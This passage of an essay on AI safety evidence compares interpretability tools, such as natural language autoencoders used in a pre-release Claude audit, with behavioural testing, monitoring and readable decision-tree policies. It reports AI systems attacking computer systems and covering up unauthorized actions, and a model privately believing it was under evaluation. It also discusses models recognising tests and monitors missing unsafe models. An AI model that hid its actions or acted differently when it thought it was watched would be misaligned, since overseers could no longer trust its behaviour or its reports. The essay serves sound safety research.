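Looking inside models still matters, and Lindsey argues that internal evidence has become more urgent. Models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators need to know what the models were responding to at the time.

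Investigating one incident requires a much smaller claim than guaranteeing safety. To show that a model represented its action as breaking a rule, researchers need good evidence about its activations during that incident. They don't need to explain the whole network or show that the same behavior could never have another cause. The finding can guide repairs and further tests, but it can't show by itself that the repaired model is safe.

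*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a new tool for this work, the natural language autoencoder, and its use in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One language model turns a list of activations into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. The two train together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

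The training does not explicitly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two models could in principle learn a code in which a false sentence still helps with the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. They also found that auditing agents with this tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than the baselines did, and could succeed without access to its training data. This is encouraging because the teams that succeeded in the hidden-objective audit could search the training data as well as the model.

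Large networks may also be easier to interpret than researchers had thought. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an audit that Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire carried out on the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90 per cent of the model's neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2 to 4 per cent looked like arbitrary mixtures. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports another Goodfire finding that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of layer increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.

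If these findings hold up, they remove one obstacle. Africa describes the broader idea as a working hypothesis, and testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs. Identifying what one neuron does also doesn't explain what thousands of neurons do together. In the Sokoban network, the labels became much more informative once researchers found the weights connecting one channel to another.

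### Testing without explaining

Many developers rely mainly on behavioural evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave. None of these methods requires explaining the network's computations.

Testing has an advantage over explanation because running an agent tests the policy and its environment together. If a robot knocks over a vase in a realistic trial, nobody has to work out separately where the robot goes and what breaks vases. Behavioural tests also provided the clearest evidence in many of the cases above, including the moved coin and the frozen opponent in Pong. Explanations sometimes helped researchers choose the test, but the failures were convincing without them.

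The main weakness of testing is that it can reveal a failure only if someone includes a situation that triggers it. A model may also recognise a test, or do well because the questions were in its training data. Barez and colleagues report that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate the score. Monitoring in real use avoids some of these problems, but it may detect a failure only after it has caused harm.

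Behavioural methods can still improve considerably. Nanda suggests questioning many copies of a model that cannot coordinate their answers, and setting traps that appear to give the model a chance to misbehave. Another suggestion is to edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have already concluded it is not being tested. Such an edit works only if the model relies on its written reasoning, which is itself a claim about the model's mechanism.

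The best argument for adding internal evidence is that it may catch unsafe models that behavioural tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10 per cent of unsafe models and internal checks miss 30 per cent. If the misses are independent, only 3 per cent of unsafe models get past both. But if the internal checks miss every model that the tests miss, 10 per cent still get past both. A safety case that counts them as two layers of defence needs evidence that they miss different models. According to Barez and colleagues, some current tools for questioning a model's activations gave auditing agents no clear gain over behavioural evidence, so a safety case cannot assume that the misses are independent.

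### Policies that people can read

Another option is to build a policy that needs no reverse-engineering, as Delfosse and colleagues did for Pong. Their decision tree receives lists of objects and relations, which are *concept bottlenecks*, stages where information has to pass through concepts that people chose. A program called an object extractor lists the objects in the picture, and fixed formulas calculate the relations. Delfosse and colleagues first train a small neural network to choose actions from the relations, then convert it into a tree. Unlike a surrogate, the tree replaces the network in the finished agent, so anything proved about the tree is true of the component that picks the actions.

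Across nine Atari games, these agents scored about as well as or better than ordinary deep networks. The kind of human guidance that corrected the Pong agents also worked in Kangaroo, where a guided agent completed the level every time in a test of the intended goal.

A small tree also makes formal verification possible. Suppose the corridor agent's entire policy is "if the coin's position is greater than mine, go right; otherwise go left". We can prove that it always reaches the coin. Let D = |c − x| be its distance from the coin. Each move follows x′ = x + m and goes towards the coin, so D falls by 1. The greatest distance is 4, so the agent reaches the coin in at most four moves from all 20 combinations of different starting cells for agent and coin. The tree "always go right" fails in 10 of these combinations, all with the coin on the agent's left.

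The proof depends on the environment's dynamics as well as the tree. On the slippery floor, where a move may leave the agent in place, the agent still reaches the coin eventually, but no fixed number of moves is guaranteed to be enough. The proof also assumes that the agent receives the coin's true position. If an object extractor reports the coin in the wrong cell, the tree will direct the agent to that cell. In the Atari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues assumed that a trained extractor was available and took the object descriptions from a separate tool. In a robot with a camera, the extractor would probably be a neural network, and much of the difficulty of verification would lie in verifying that network.

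Readability has other drawbacks. Someone has to choose the concepts in advance, and the agent may perform badly if an important one is missing. Barez and colleagues describe newer designs that recover the lost accuracy by letting extra information through the bottleneck, but people can't necessarily interpret that information. A tree can also become too large to read. One with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million end points, though a computer may still be able to check it.

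Fixed concepts are a particular weakness when nobody knows what might go wrong, because a list written in advance may omit the concept behind an unexpected failure. Some researchers instead train networks to use only a few connections or active features at a time, leaving them free to learn their own concepts. Barez and colleagues report that this also reduces accuracy, although larger networks can recover the loss. People still have to work out what the learned concepts mean, so claims about them need the same experiments as any other mechanistic account, but the network has fewer parts to check.
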